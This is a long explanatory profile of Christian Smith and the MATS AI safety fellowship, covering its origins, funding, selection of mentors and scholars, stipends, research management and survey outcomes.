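# Christian Smith and the building of the MATS alignment research program

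## Who Christian Smith is and what he helped to build

Christian Smith is the chief operating officer and a co-founder of MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, where ML means machine learning), a nonprofit that trains people for research on the safety of artificial intelligence. Each newcomer works under an established researcher for about three months, while MATS covers living costs and provides office space, computing and coaching. By August 2026 MATS counted 631 alumni. Smith has helped to run the program since mid-2022 and co-founded the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared research centre. He is neither the Notre Dame sociologist Christian Smith nor Chris Smith, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum.

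### Why newcomers to AI safety look for mentors

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Much of it concerns alignment, which means getting a system to pursue what its developers intend, including in situations they did not foresee. Some researchers experiment on existing models, for instance by tracing what happens inside a network as it produces an answer (interpretability) or testing it for dangerous abilities (evaluations). Others work on mathematical theory, computer security, or the laws and institutions that govern AI.

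A beginner can learn the basics of alignment alone or in a reading group, but the next step is harder. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a university group concerned with threats to human survival, announced the first version of MATS in December 2021. SERI said the program was meant to help people who had finished an introductory course move into part-time or full-time work on alignment problems.

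Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS with Smith, told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, about two further obstacles. People in the field's shared offices learn things that nobody publishes, partly because researchers hesitate to put frank opinions in writing. Funders also rely on references from senior researchers, and someone working alone has no way to get one. If Kidd is right, a mentor provides access to a small professional network as well as technical supervision.

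Thomas Larsen, a former participant, estimates that he learned more than three times as fast in the program as he would have by himself. He had been planning to study an abstruse mathematical theory "because I liked math". His testimonial appears on MATS's home page, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. Because MATS chose it for publicity, it is weak evidence of how much the program helps, though it does illustrate the problem the program addresses.

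### What a fellow receives

MATS long called its participants scholars and now calls them fellows. Each fellow joins a stream, which consists of a research agenda, the mentor or mentors who lead it, and the fellows working on it. For the next cohort, which runs from 19 January to 10 April 2027, MATS offers a stipend of $6,400 a month plus housing, meals and travel. Fellows on technical topics can spend up to $16,000 a month on computing, and other fellows up to $8,000. Fellows work in an office in Berkeley or London, depending on their mentor's preference, though MATS admits exceptional candidates remotely case by case. Every fellow has a research manager, a member of MATS staff who helps plan the project and keep it moving.

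MATS recently raised its stipend to $19,200 per fellow. The home page still shows the Summer 2026 rate of $1,250 a week, or $15,000 over twelve weeks.

The twelve weeks make up the Research Phase, in which fellows carry out a project, attend seminars and workshops, and present their results at a closing symposium. Those who want to continue can apply for the Extension Phase, a further six to twelve months of research funded at $7,680 a month. More than 80% of fellows who apply are accepted, so the program lasts closer to a year than three months for most who want to stay.

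### From a pilot of five to an independent charity

The pilot was small, and Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, did all the mentoring. The organisers asked discussion leaders on an introductory course, AGI Safety Fundamentals, to name promising participants, interviewed them, and paid them for a six-week trial at ten hours a week. They worked through Hubinger's reading list, and each wrote a post for public comment explaining and extending a piece of existing research from a selection he had made. Hubinger judged the posts and decided who would go on to two months of original research on problems from another of his lists. SERI hoped to repeat the program if he thought the research was good.

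The scope was also narrow, since the organisers used "alignment theory" to mean reasoning about the problem from first principles rather than running experiments. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended three early grants for the program, totalling $195,000. The money went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that handled finances for SERI's project.

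Kidd told Haimes that he was one of five participants and had come from a physics PhD in Australia, where he had also run a local effective altruism group. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.) During the pilot he travelled to Berkeley, met the organisers and made recommendations, and they invited him to help with the next round. The organisers later left. Oliver Zhang went to co-found the Center for AI Safety with the researcher Dan Hendrycks, and Victor Warlop left after helping with one more program. Smith, in Kidd's words, "joined shortly thereafter", and the two have run MATS since.

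The Org's directory page *Christian Smith* dates Smith's start at MATS to June 2022, which fits the bylines on the program's public calls for applicants. Kidd, Warlop and Oliver Z (2022) signed the late April call, *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*. By 8 October, Smith had replaced Zhang as a signatory of the next call, *SERI MATS Program* (Kidd, Warlop and Smith, 2022). Warlop, one of the original organisers, signed both and was still there when Smith arrived, so the handover was more gradual than Kidd's summary suggests.

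Around June 2022, MATS also moved beyond its pilot stage. According to MATS's alumnus profile *Thomas Larsen*, the summer 2022 cohort was the first at full scale, with 31 scholars and seven mentors, and ran for five weeks online and eight in Berkeley.

MATS calls Smith a co-founder, although by Kidd's account the program existed before Smith joined. Kidd, who was a participant in the pilot, is also called a co-founder, and in the same interview he calls Zhang "the other co-founder" of the original program. Most likely, the title covers two foundings. Warlop and Zhang started a Stanford-backed scheme, which later became the present organisation. MATS's *Financial Transparency* records that the program had no independent finances until 2024 and operated under BERI's sponsorship. It has since become a charity in its own right with a British subsidiary, and Kidd and Smith were in charge when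 that happened. This explanation fits both Smith's title and Kidd's account, though MATS's team page does not state it.

The October 2022 call, the earliest known text with Smith's name on it, describes the program soon after he arrived. SERI and BERI ran it jointly. Accepted applicants first did six weeks of online training at 10 to 20 hours a week. A selected group then spent two months full time in Berkeley, and some could continue for another two months in Berkeley or London. Mentors gave their scholars one or two hours a week. They chose the initial research direction, and scholars were expected to develop their own over time. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund, offered $6,000 for completing the training and $16,000 for completing the Berkeley stage.

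The call listed the FTX Future Fund among the places where scholars might later seek money. The fund was the philanthropic arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed the following month. Kidd told Haimes that MATS had never taken FTX money, and Kidd counts the program among the few projects from that free-spending summer that survived.

That winter's program had 17 mentors and 58 fellows, according to *Jesse Hoogland*, another MATS alumnus profile. MATS also set up a team to coach scholars, the forerunner of today's research managers. A separate grant of $457,380 to the AI company Conjecture paid for the London extension's office space and operations. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London* dates the grant to October 2022.

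A year later, 63 scholars worked with 20 mentors, according to a retrospective on the winter 2023–24 program by Rocket (a forum username), Vaughan and colleagues. By summer 2025 there were 98 scholars and 57 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*. The number of mentors has grown faster than the number of scholars, so the ratio fell from more than four scholars per mentor in summer 2022 to fewer than two in summer 2025. MATS no longer depends on one researcher's judgement, though the ratio doesn't directly measure how much attention each scholar gets, because some streams have several mentors.

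### Smith's background and titles

Smith came to MATS from physics, teaching and event organising. He studied particle physics and pedagogy at Stanford, and The Org lists his 2020 degree as a Bachelor of Science in the pedagogy of physics. He did research at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and at SLAC, the accelerator laboratory at Stanford. He also held several operations jobs, including coordinating events for the Centre for Effective Altruism.

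MATS adds that he organised educational programs "like the Uncommon Sense Seminar". This is probably the seminar described in *Uncommon Sense*, an archived web page from about 2021, although Smith's name does not appear there. Stanford students taught the free online course to high-school pupils for an hour every Wednesday. They covered statistics, forecasting, game theory and cognitive biases, largely through exercises such as warm-up estimation problems, a simulated nuclear crisis and a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Admissions were selective to keep groups small. The organisers later ended the course.

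Nothing in these biographies suggests that Smith did AI research before MATS, while Kidd did independent alignment research for SERI as well as his doctorate. Their current titles roughly reflect this difference. Early in 2026, MATS's *Christian Smith* and *Ryan Kidd* listed them both as co-executive directors. By November, MATS listed Kidd as chief executive and president and Smith as chief operating officer, with both still co-founders. MATS does not appear to have announced the change, and its team page gives neither a date nor a reason. Whether the change affected their daily work is unknown.

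### MATS in late 2026

The most recent cohort ran for ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December 2026, in Berkeley and London. The cohorts before and after it are twelve weeks long. Applications for the summer of 2027 open on 17 December. The pilot's whole purpose was theory, but MATS now admits people to seven tracks: empirical research, theory, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, systems security, biosecurity, and the founding of new organisations.

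MATS's total number of fellows was 446 when it invited applications for Summer 2026 and 631 that August. The increase of 185 may include more than one cohort, so it cannot be taken as the size of a single cohort.

The staff has grown with the intake. MATS lists more than 25 research managers on its research team, among them former diplomats, neuroscientists, software engineers and an actuary. A program team selects fellows and mentors and studies the program's impact, an operations team runs the offices and housing, and a community team looks after fellows' well-being. Other staff handle computing, finance, recruitment, security and communications. The board includes Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, which supplies some of the program's mentors.

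The cash gifts listed in MATS's public donation records add up to about $20.9 million for 2025, up from roughly $6.2 million in 2024. About $15.5 million of the 2025 money came from Coefficient Giving and another $4.6 million from Good Ventures, the foundation that is Coefficient Giving's main funder. MATS still depends on essentially the same source of money as its pilot did.

In August 2026 MATS was launching the MATS Residency, a program separate from its fellowship. A notice circulated that month that applications for the Residency's "2027 Winter intake" would open on the 25th, and they stayed open until 31 October. The notice is easy to confuse with the call for January's fellowship, which had a deadline of 6 September. MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk* sets out the terms. Residents pursue their own agendas for 6 to 24 months on $155,000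 to $285,000 a year, in London, Berkeley or Washington, DC, and MATS will take up to 30 of them annually. They may consult advisers, but no mentor chooses their topic. The Residency therefore serves people who already have the independence that the fellowship is supposed to develop.

### What Smith has signed

Smith appears to have published no essay, talk or interview of his own. His opinions can be found mainly in documents he signed with colleagues, including the October 2022 call for applicants, where his name is last of three, and the much fuller retrospective on the winter 2023–24 program, where it is fourth of eight.

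It is reasonable to assume that a co-director who signs an account of his own program has read it, accepts its main claims and will answer for them. When Kidd and colleagues wrote in 2022 that scholars should "over time, become strong, independent researchers", Smith was publicly committing himself to that aim. But the byline doesn't show who proposed the aim, who wrote the sentence, or whether Smith alone would have put it more strongly or more weakly. Documents of this kind are also written on behalf of an institution that is recruiting applicants or accounting for its work, and they tend to leave out private doubts. A claim in the retrospective is best treated as the agreed position of eight people.

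Kidd's interviews and solo essays are weaker evidence still, since two people can run an organisation together for years and disagree about a good deal. A partial exception is his explanation to Haimes of why MATS outlived so many similar projects. Kidd credited his and Smith's determination to do things "the right way", by which he meant having a human resources department and a policy to keep fellows and mentors safe. This is second-hand, but it comes from the person who has worked with Smith longest at MATS. His second reason, in the same answer, was the effort to work out how the program's main funder made decisions and to build a better process for choosing mentors, but he described that effort using "I" and did not mention Smith.

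## How MATS chooses mentors and scholars

MATS chooses its mentors first, then lets them choose their scholars. Smith is a named author on two reports of how this worked, *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* by Rocket, Gil and colleagues and the winter 2023–24 retrospective. According to the acknowledgements, he helped Kidd manage and edit the summer report and edited particular sections of the winter one.

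### Six questions about a mentor

Researchers who wanted to mentor filled in a form, and the MATS Executive, the program's leadership, decided whom to support. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues list the questions that mattered most for the winter cohort:

1. How much would extra work on this agenda reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe?
2. What do trusted experts think of the person and the agenda?
3. How much "exploration value" does the agenda have? Could it start a new paradigm if the field needed one?
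4. How much has the person done in research and mentoring?
5. What would the person do with the time if MATS did not support them?
6. How would supporting them shape ideas and talent across the field?

A professor with a steady supply of doctoral students might score well on the first four questions and still be a poor use of places, because MATS would add little.

The summer list was the same but had no question about expert opinion. Kidd's interview with Haimes helps explain why that question was added. In 2022, Kidd mostly picked people whose writing had influenced him or who used the same shared office. Once the program had funding for 60 participants, this seemed to him an arbitrary way to set the direction of a field, and he asked senior researchers for advice.

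MATS also considers how mentors fit together. Rocket and colleagues want a "diverse portfolio of research bets", so that some agendas may help even if others fail. Each additional mentor on the same agenda is therefore worth less, while a mentor whose work complements someone else's is worth more. The Executive has no hope of finding the exact best combination, so it simplifies the problem by planning one cohort at a time. It spends its money on that cohort instead of saving for later ones, partly because even the applicants who just miss out are usually talented.

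At first, MATS turned down only about two people who offered to mentor, according to a representative's comment under the summer retrospective. The Executive's judgements therefore mainly affected how many scholars each mentor received.

### Dividing up the places

Money was short in both cohorts. Each mentor named a maximum number of scholars, and the Executive assigned places up to that maximum by asking what one more scholar would add under each mentor.

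Here is an example with invented numbers. Four places are left for an experienced mentor and a new one, and the Executive values each further scholar as follows:

| | First scholar | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced mentor | 10 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| New mentor | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The experienced mentor gets the first two places, worth 10 and 8. The new mentor gets the third place, because a first scholar there is worth 7 and a third scholar under the experienced mentor is worth only 6. The fourth goes to the experienced mentor. The total value is 31, compared with 29 for an even split and 27 if the experienced mentor took everyone. But if the two mentors' agendas were so similar that the new mentor's first scholar added only 2, all four places should go to the experienced mentor.

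Neither retrospective contains scores like these. According to the summer retrospective, the Executive relied on its "sense of marginal value", so an outsider cannot check a particular allocation.

### From several hundred applicants to about sixty

Candidates for the winter cohort applied to a particular mentor. MATS told them that their earlier research and their answers to the mentor's questions would count most. One mentor asked applicants for their favourite definition of a stochastic hybrid system, a mathematical model that combines gradual change, sudden jumps and chance. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, asked for about ten hours of work on a small open problem. He then took 30 people into a month of online training that ended in a research sprint, and kept ten of them.

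In summer 2023, 461 people applied to MATS. It admitted 69 of them (15%) to the training stage, and 60 took part in the Research Phase. In winter, there were 429 applicants and 63 scholars, again about 15%. An applicant's chances depended heavily on which mentor they chose. In summer, mentors accepted between 0% and 31% of their applicants, with one mentor finding nobody good enough. In winter, the range was 2.6% to 33%.

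MATS looks for depth (technical skill in one area), breadth (knowledge of the field's agendas and organisations) and taste (judgement about what to investigate and when to give up). For its winter program, it described the ideal candidate as someone who had postgraduate-level research experience, knew as much as an introductory alignment course would teach, and wanted a career in reducing AI risk. It also encouraged people who didn't fit this description to apply.

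After the summer cohort, Rocket and colleagues concluded that they should have screened applicants more strictly. They thought some scholars were unlikely to do research that would justify mentoring them, and that a better application process could have identified those people. MATS therefore hired CodeSignal, a company that runs programming tests, to test winter applicants for the more experimental streams. MATS could afford to test only 20–32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors still had to read every application to decide who would take a test.

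Of the scholars mentors accepted, 40% had a perfect score of 600, compared with 15% of applicants. Mentors also rejected some applicants with perfect scores. One mentor turned down an applicant with a perfect score and another with a nearly perfect one, and later said in a survey that they wished applicants had more programming experience.

### Is strict filtering justified?

Both retrospectives quote this rule from an earlier MATS document: "We'd rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admitting a weak participant." The rule is based on the premises that mentors have little time and that a few exceptional people are likely to account for most of the program's impact.

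The winter survey partly supports the premise about mentors' time. For 95% of mentors, an extra scholar would have taken time from their own projects. But most mentors received fewer scholars than they had asked for, because MATS lacked the money to fund more. If money is the limit, MATS should rank applicants carefully and fill every place it can pay for. Only a shortage of mentors' time justifies leaving a place empty, as the summer mentor who took nobody did.

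Willing mentors have since become plentiful. MATS expected to admit 80 scholars for winter 2024–25, but its 87 prospective mentors wanted 223 in total. The best mentors' time may still be scarce, and Kidd told Haimes he still considers mentorship the field's main bottleneck.

The retrospectives include no measurements to support the premise about exceptional people. A MATS representative wrote under the summer report that the top one to five scholars might plausibly account for most of the impact, and that the team wanted to investigate. If so, rejecting one of those people is a far worse mistake than admitting several who achieve little, which is why start-up investors tolerate so many failures. Concentrated impact is a good reason to test applicants carefully, but it counts against preferring false rejections, so that preference has to be justified by the demands on mentors' time.

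Careful testing helps only if applications show who will do well. In an unsigned analysis dated 10 May, MATS (2026) compared applications with the ratings that mentors later gave scholars. Information in the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings for the three cohorts from winter 2024–25 to winter 2026.

The CodeSignal test did worse. In random pairs of one admitted and one rejected applicant, the admitted applicant had the higher score 70–78% of the time, but scores had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. The author recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight.

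That conclusion may be too strong. Mentors rate only the people who got in, and most of those already program well, so a test could screen out weak programmers and still fail to distinguish among the rest. Mentors who accept a low scorer presumably do so because of some other strength, which would weaken the correlation further. The ratings are also crude, because mentors who rate someone highly on one quality tend to rate them highly on all of them. Still, the results give little reason to think that MATS can reliably pick the exceptional few from a pool of good candidates, and luck probably plays a large part near the cut-off.

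The selection process also takes up rejected applicants' time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) recorded 22 hours of work on a MATS application that ended without an offer: four on the general form, 13 on questions for particular streams, two on CodeSignal and three on a work test. yeedrag recommends reusing the polished answers for other fellowships. Rocket and colleagues accept that a hard process discourages some promising people from applying, but say, based on conversations with past applicants and scholars, that applicants often find the problems fun and useful. Neither retrospective includes follow-up data on the people MATS rejected, so the number of good researchers lost this way is unknown.

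MATS also gives less weight to what scholars would otherwise do than to what mentors would otherwise do. Kidd told Haimes that the program picks the best people rather than those it could improve the most, because the best people will be able to lead research and supervise others sooner. Eight of the winter scholars said they would probably have done alignment research with a mentor anyway. A slightly weaker candidate without that option might have gained more from a place in the program.

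### Lower pay, more places

For winter 2023–24, MATS and AI Safety Support, the charity that paid the scholars, cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour. They had asked alumni to name the lowest stipend they would have accepted. The average answer was $13.50 an hour, and 35% would have taken part unpaid. Excluding that group, the average was $21.79. The new rate, $4,800 a month, would have been enough for 85% of respondents.

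Rocket and colleagues estimate that cutting the stipend from $40 to $30 allowed MATS to accept about 18 more scholars. The stipend money for 63 scholars at $30 would have paid for about 47 at $40, a difference of about 16. The estimate therefore seems to treat stipends as almost the whole cost of a scholar. If housing and office space also came out of the budget, the true gain was smaller.

The authors admit that the survey suffers from survivorship bias, because anyone who found the stipend too low never became an alumnus. Alumni also answered already knowing how useful the program had been to them. The authors reply that these problems would exist at any stipend. That is true, but it means the survey could not show how many people a lower stipend would deter, though the authors had heard of one such person.

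Some alumni said their figures were low because they had savings or a job to return to, so a cut probably hurts most those who have neither. MATS has since reversed the cut. Its stipend was $5,000 a month in autumn 2026 and will be $6,400 from January. That is $40 an hour by the retrospective's conversion, though inflation has made that worth less than it was in 2023.

### Steering a small field

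Rocket and colleagues put the number of technical AI safety researchers at about 500, so a program that trains 60 people at a time can unintentionally change the make-up of the field. At the winter cohort's closing symposium, 52% of the talks featured interpretability, and 37% featured mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the algorithms inside a neural network. Rocket and colleagues thought this was too much and promised more work on evaluations, on control (keeping an AI system from doing damage even if it has bad aims) and on scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check). They also planned to add governance mentors.

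The promised shift followed, and MATS had at least four governance mentors the next summer. In winter 2024–25, the program accepted 7 of 24 prospective interpretability mentors but 11 of 18 in oversight and control. Interpretability mentors received 23% of the scholars.

Any program that has to turn mentors away will favour some research agendas over others, so it matters whose judgement it follows. For winter 2024–25, MATS asked 12 advisors to score prospective mentors from 1 to 10. It accepted those who averaged 7 or more and deliberately chose some of those between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research, partly to offset the advisors' own leanings.

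MATS at first kept the advisors' names private so that they could be frank, as academic journals do with reviewers. A commenter objected that nobody could judge the process from statistics about anonymous people, and MATS later named 10 of the 12. Three of them, Nanda, Ethan Perez and Lee Sharkey, had mentored for MATS in 2023. Advisors had to declare conflicts of interest, and MATS ignored any rating they gave themselves. But established mentors still help decide who joins them, and their idea of good research may carry over to the next cohort.

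About a third of the summer cohort's projects were evaluations or demonstrations, and a fifth were mechanistic interpretability. One reader of the summer retrospective thought that half those shares or less might be right, and feared that MATS was favouring work with quick, visible results over speculative and neglected ideas. A MATS representative replied that projects which often "touch reality" usually offer the best expected value, and listed several speculative agendas that the program had supported. A selection procedure cannot settle this disagreement about which research is valuable.

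### How much do funders decide?

The representative added that the choice of mentors was "somewhat conditioned on the preferences of our funders", although MATS largely agreed with those preferences. One way this happens, according to the winter retrospective, is that the number of scholars MATS can support depends on its funding, which depends partly on how much funders like the mentors.

Kidd told Haimes that, after studying how Coefficient Giving made its decisions, he had built a mentor selection committee from the kinds of experts it would consult. Haimes called this a red flag, or at least an orange one, because MATS seemed to be choosing mentors according to where its money came from. "Not at all," Kidd answered. He conceded that MATS had discussed research topics with the funder more in the early days, but said that for at least two and a half years it had made its own choices without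 consulting Coefficient Giving, which trusted the process. He added that some smaller funders were more particular about what they would support.

Haimes's concern does not depend on whether Coefficient Giving approves individual mentors, and Kidd may well be right that nobody there does. If MATS relies on the same experts as its funder, the two will tend to favour the same research and miss the same things. A MATS representative also gave funders a larger role than Kidd described, in a period when he says MATS was deciding alone. Defending anonymous advisors for the winter 2024–25 cohort, the representative compared the program to a journal whose integrity depends on its editors, and identified those editors as "the MATS team and our primary funders".

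### Selection in 2026

The process is now much larger. Kidd said 275 people applied to mentor in summer 2026 and 30 advisors reviewed them. MATS accepted roughly the top 10% and rejected the bottom 40% outright. About half of the mentors it accepted came from the group in between. For returning mentors in that group, MATS looked at ratings from their former scholars and from staff. It chose new mentors partly on merit and partly to cover a list of promising agendas.

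Kidd also said that he gives other programs the names of good mentors whom MATS turns away, at least a hundred of them. This makes a rejection matter less, though it may also spread the judgement of MATS's advisors to programs that appear independent. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, published on 2 December 2026, collects projects and mentor streams from MATS and three other programs (SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) and labels them by theme. Garg, who has been applying for AI safety positions, treats each project as a bet on what the next researchers should learn. On that view, a gap in MATS's portfolio matters less if another program fills it than if all of them share it.

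Admission has become much harder for scholars. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage), according to a comment from the program's side, *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*.

In summer 2026, MATS reviewed applications centrally for the first time, having previously left this largely to the streams. About 2,200 people applied. A language model graded an initial screen and then scored the remaining applicants on research skill, technical ability and soft skills. Roughly 600 then applied to particular streams, whose mentors ranked them, and MATS made about 120 offers. Nanda still ran a separate process. Many applicants for experimental research also took a test of research taste. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* lists "Cheated" as one possible result, for people who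 misused AI tools.

Mentors still choose their scholars, but from a pool that software has already narrowed. The combined score predicts whom mentors will rank, but it is unknown whether it predicts good research, because the May analysis had no mentor ratings for that cohort.

The same analysis found that a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation helped applicants more than any other kind, and recommended pointing such references out to reviewers. That would favour people who already know someone in the field. But outsiders do get in. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes how an applicant with no machine-learning experience on their résumé won a place in an OpenAI stream for autumn 2026. MATS's *Autumn 2026* still listed coding assessments among the possible tests for that cohort, so the program may not have fully followed the advice about CodeSignal.

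It is hard to tell whether tougher selection has produced better scholars. The comment about the rising bar lists mentor ratings among the measures that have "consistently increased". But in the May analysis, the average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in all four cohorts from summer 2024 to winter 2026, with no visible jump when MATS introduced some central review. Mentors may have raised their standards as scholars improved, which would keep ratings flat despite real progress, or the extra filtering may have made little difference.

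## What MATS provides besides a mentor, and how well it works

Scholars spend little of their week with their mentors. Rocket and colleagues found that in winter 2023–24, the median scholar's mentor spent two hours a week communicating with them. Scholars spent the rest of the full-time program on their own research, conversations with one another, and whatever MATS staff arranged.

### Depth, breadth and taste

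MATS tries to develop in scholars the same three qualities it looks for in applicants: technical depth, broad knowledge of the field and good research taste. It defines breadth to include a "toolbox" of theorems from other subfields and the ability to review literature. By the winter cohort, Rocket and colleagues' definition of taste also included presenting findings well and weighing the risk that a project might speed up AI's capabilities.

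Scholars develop depth and taste mainly by doing research under a mentor, though mentors vary widely in how much they leave to scholars' judgement. In summer 2023, about a quarter of scholars had complete control over their research direction, and another quarter worked on an assigned project or picked one from a list.

MATS has found broad knowledge of alignment harder to teach. In summer it asked scholars to take Alignment 201, an existing course, in four discussion sessions before they came to Berkeley. About a quarter attended none and only 15% attended all four, partly because some mentors told scholars to put other reading first. For winter, MATS wrote its own series of seven weekly discussions, on questions such as how hard alignment is and which government measures would reduce risk. The median scholar went to four, and more than half of the scholars wanted fewer discussions, so MATS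 decided to make future ones opt-in. It also cut guest seminars from 23 to 12 because attendance had been low.

Two assignments make scholars explain their work to people outside their stream. Halfway through the Research Phase, each scholar submits a research plan explaining how AI might cause serious harm, how the research would help prevent that (its "theory of change"), and what the scholar will do. In winter, ten alumni marked the plans out of 100, and the median score was 76. At the closing symposium, scholars give ten-minute talks, which the audience marks for content (50 points), motivation (30) and style (20). The average mark was 86 in both cohorts.

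The plan also serves as a draft grant application. Before the winter program, 69% of scholars lacked confidence in applying for a grant, and by the end 82% felt confident. The Long-Term Future Fund then supported 30 of the 42 who applied. Its decisions are the closest thing in either retrospective to an outside assessment of scholars' work. However, Thomas Larsen, the alumnus whose testimonial MATS uses, was by then a grantmaker at the fund and had run a workshop for the applicants.

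Neither retrospective checks whether people with better plans went on to do better research. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, an analysis of three later cohorts, was designed to test this. Its premise was that grades unrelated to mentors' evaluations or later publications would be "essentially noise".

### Help from someone who is not judging

Besides teaching scholars, mentors recommend them for the Extension Phase, and their opinions may reach funders. A scholar who is stuck or has fallen out with a collaborator therefore has a reason not to tell their mentor, even though the mentor is the person best placed to help.

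Kidd proposed a remedy in December 2022, in *Air-gapping evaluation and support*. He borrowed the term from computer security, where an air-gapped machine has no connection to outside networks. Evaluators look for flaws, while supporters help fix them and so need people to disclose them. Evaluators could promise not to hold such disclosures against anyone, but Kidd thought this promise would be hard to enforce convincingly. He therefore wanted separate supporters who would not share what they heard with evaluators, unless disclosure might prevent harm to others.

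An air gap helps only to the extent that people trust it. Kidd cited the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism as an example of a confidential service. A reader replied "They are not air-gaped!" and linked to a discussion of that team's work.

MATS applied the idea through its Scholar Support team, which had five coaches in summer 2023. They helped with planning, productivity, careers and communication, and did not share what they learned with mentors or other evaluators. Rocket and colleagues gave two further reasons for having such a team: mentors were short of time, and a good researcher is not necessarily a good career coach.

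Scholars mostly agreed. Of those who had used the service, 35% thought their mentor could have provided little or none of its value even with more time, and only 15% thought the mentor could have provided nearly all of it. Just over half doubted that their mentor would have given them more time if asked.

The coaches left it to scholars to book meetings, and 49 of the 60 booked at least one. Ten scholars used half of the 160 hours, averaging about eight hours each, or an hour a week. The other 39 averaged about two hours over the summer.

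### From coaching to research management

By the end of that summer, Rocket and colleagues suspected that strict confidentiality had too many drawbacks. Mentors would benefit from knowing how their scholars were doing, and coaches could help more if they knew what the mentors wanted.

In autumn 2023, MATS tried an alternative with Ethan Perez's scholars. Each scholar had a compulsory weekly meeting with a staff member, who asked about the project's progress and obstacles, whether the scholar needed more computing power, and whether they had feedback for Perez. The staff member then sent Perez a weekly report. Perez said the reports gave him almost all the value of his own one-to-one check-ins.

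MATS adopted the model for most of the winter program and called it research management. Previously, two scholars with the same mentor might have had different coaches, but now one manager could follow a whole stream and notice problems that its scholars shared.

Managers can now pass information across the air gap to mentors, though MATS said they would do so with the scholar's consent. In the comments under *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, a staff member who had written reports for Perez recalled letting scholars edit them first. One mentor valued the updates as a check on anything a scholar "doesn't say directly to me", which is the sort of information Scholar Support had kept confidential. Scholars may still have trusted their managers, and one wrote that the main benefit was having someone to talk to safely. But a scholar who wants to keep a problem from a mentor now has to ask what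 the report will include.

Another commenter wondered whether scholars should write the reports themselves, since keeping a supervisor informed is a skill researchers need. Staff agreed that researchers need this skill but were reluctant to spend much of a crowded ten weeks on it. They also thought research management worked better than Scholar Support because managers approached everyone, including people who would not have asked for help.

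In its surveys, MATS asked scholars how large a grant they would have accepted instead of the meetings and how many extra productive hours the meetings had given them, which allows a rough comparison.

| | Scholar Support, summer 2023 | Research management, winter 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of Research Phase | 8 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Would recommend it (mean, out of 10) | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Equivalent grant, mean | $3,705 | $1,711 |
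| Equivalent grant, median | $750 | $1,000 |
| Extra productive hours, mean | 22 | 21 |
| Extra productive hours, median | 8 | 10 |

In summer, the mean grant was almost five times the median. Half of the respondents valued their coaching at $750 or less, but a few named very large sums, including one who confirmed that $40,000 was not a typo. About 30 people answered the hours question, judging by its total and mean. If as many answered the money question, the $40,000 answer made up more than a third of the total value, and the mean without it would have been about $2,450.

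The median is a better guide to what a typical scholar can expect. A funder deciding whether to pay for the service needs the total, and therefore the mean, although much of that total depends on one answer.

The gap was much smaller in winter, which would fit with managers spreading their attention more evenly. But the typical scholar gained about an hour a week under either system. Any improvement from research management was probably greater for mentors, whom Scholar Support had seldom met. The median mentor valued the service at $3,000 and reported saving four hours, and all but one wanted to keep the same manager. 57% told MATS they probably would not have provided this help themselves.

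Of the mentors who had a research manager, 40% suggested that managers should know more about research. Rocket and colleagues promised to give research experience more weight in hiring, but it has not become essential. *About my job*, for example, is by a MATS research manager who previously spent ten years managing technical products in finance.

### Community health

The most private problems go to a community manager, who handles conflicts, gives emotional support and refers people to medical or mental health services. In summer, Rocket and colleagues called it "essential" to keep this role strictly separate from evaluation. The softer winter wording was that staff would keep the two apart "when appropriate".

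About 15% of scholars accounted for most of the service's summer meetings, and in both cohorts the median scholar gained no productive hours from it. These figures are a poor measure of a service meant for emergencies. One scholar who twice became frightened during the program found the manager "very kind and supportive", and several who never needed help were glad it was there.

Kidd was referring partly to this role when he told Haimes that he and Smith were both determined to run MATS properly. He believed the community health policy had prevented several potential problems at MATS, and he contrasted MATS with field-building projects that resisted restrictions. But he thought how MATS dealt with its main funder had probably mattered more to its survival.

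*What I like about MATS and Research Management*, a research manager's account of working in the London office, fits Kidd's description. When the research manager became unwell, the head of the London team arranged two weeks of paid medical leave and then a gradual return on full pay. This is one case, involving an employee rather than a scholar.

### What scholars and mentors reported

At the end of each Research Phase, MATS asked scholars how likely they were to recommend the program, on a scale of 1 to 10. The mean was 8.9 in summer and 9.2 in winter. Their mean rating for their mentors was 8.0 in summer and 8.1 in winter.

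Scholars valued MATS for more than its mentoring. In the summer cohort, 61% of scholars credited their mentor with at least half the program's value. In the winter cohort, 38% called mentoring the most valuable part, and half of the remaining scholars chose their peers in the program. The median winter scholar also left knowing five more professionals they could ask for advice.

To measure skills, MATS had winter scholars rate themselves at the start and end of the program. The average gains, in points out of ten, were 1.93 for breadth, 1.53 for depth, 1.35 for taste and 1.25 for theory of change. On the taste scale, 5 means a person can tell when they are stuck, and 8 means they can usually find and pursue a fruitful direction alone. The average gain in taste was a little less than half the distance between those two levels, which is respectable for ten weeks.

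Theory of change was the weak point in both cohorts. It had the smallest gain in the winter cohort and the lowest self-rating in the summer cohort, and summer scholars also lost many marks on that part of the research plan. The program seems to have been better at teaching people to do research than to explain why that research would make AI safer.

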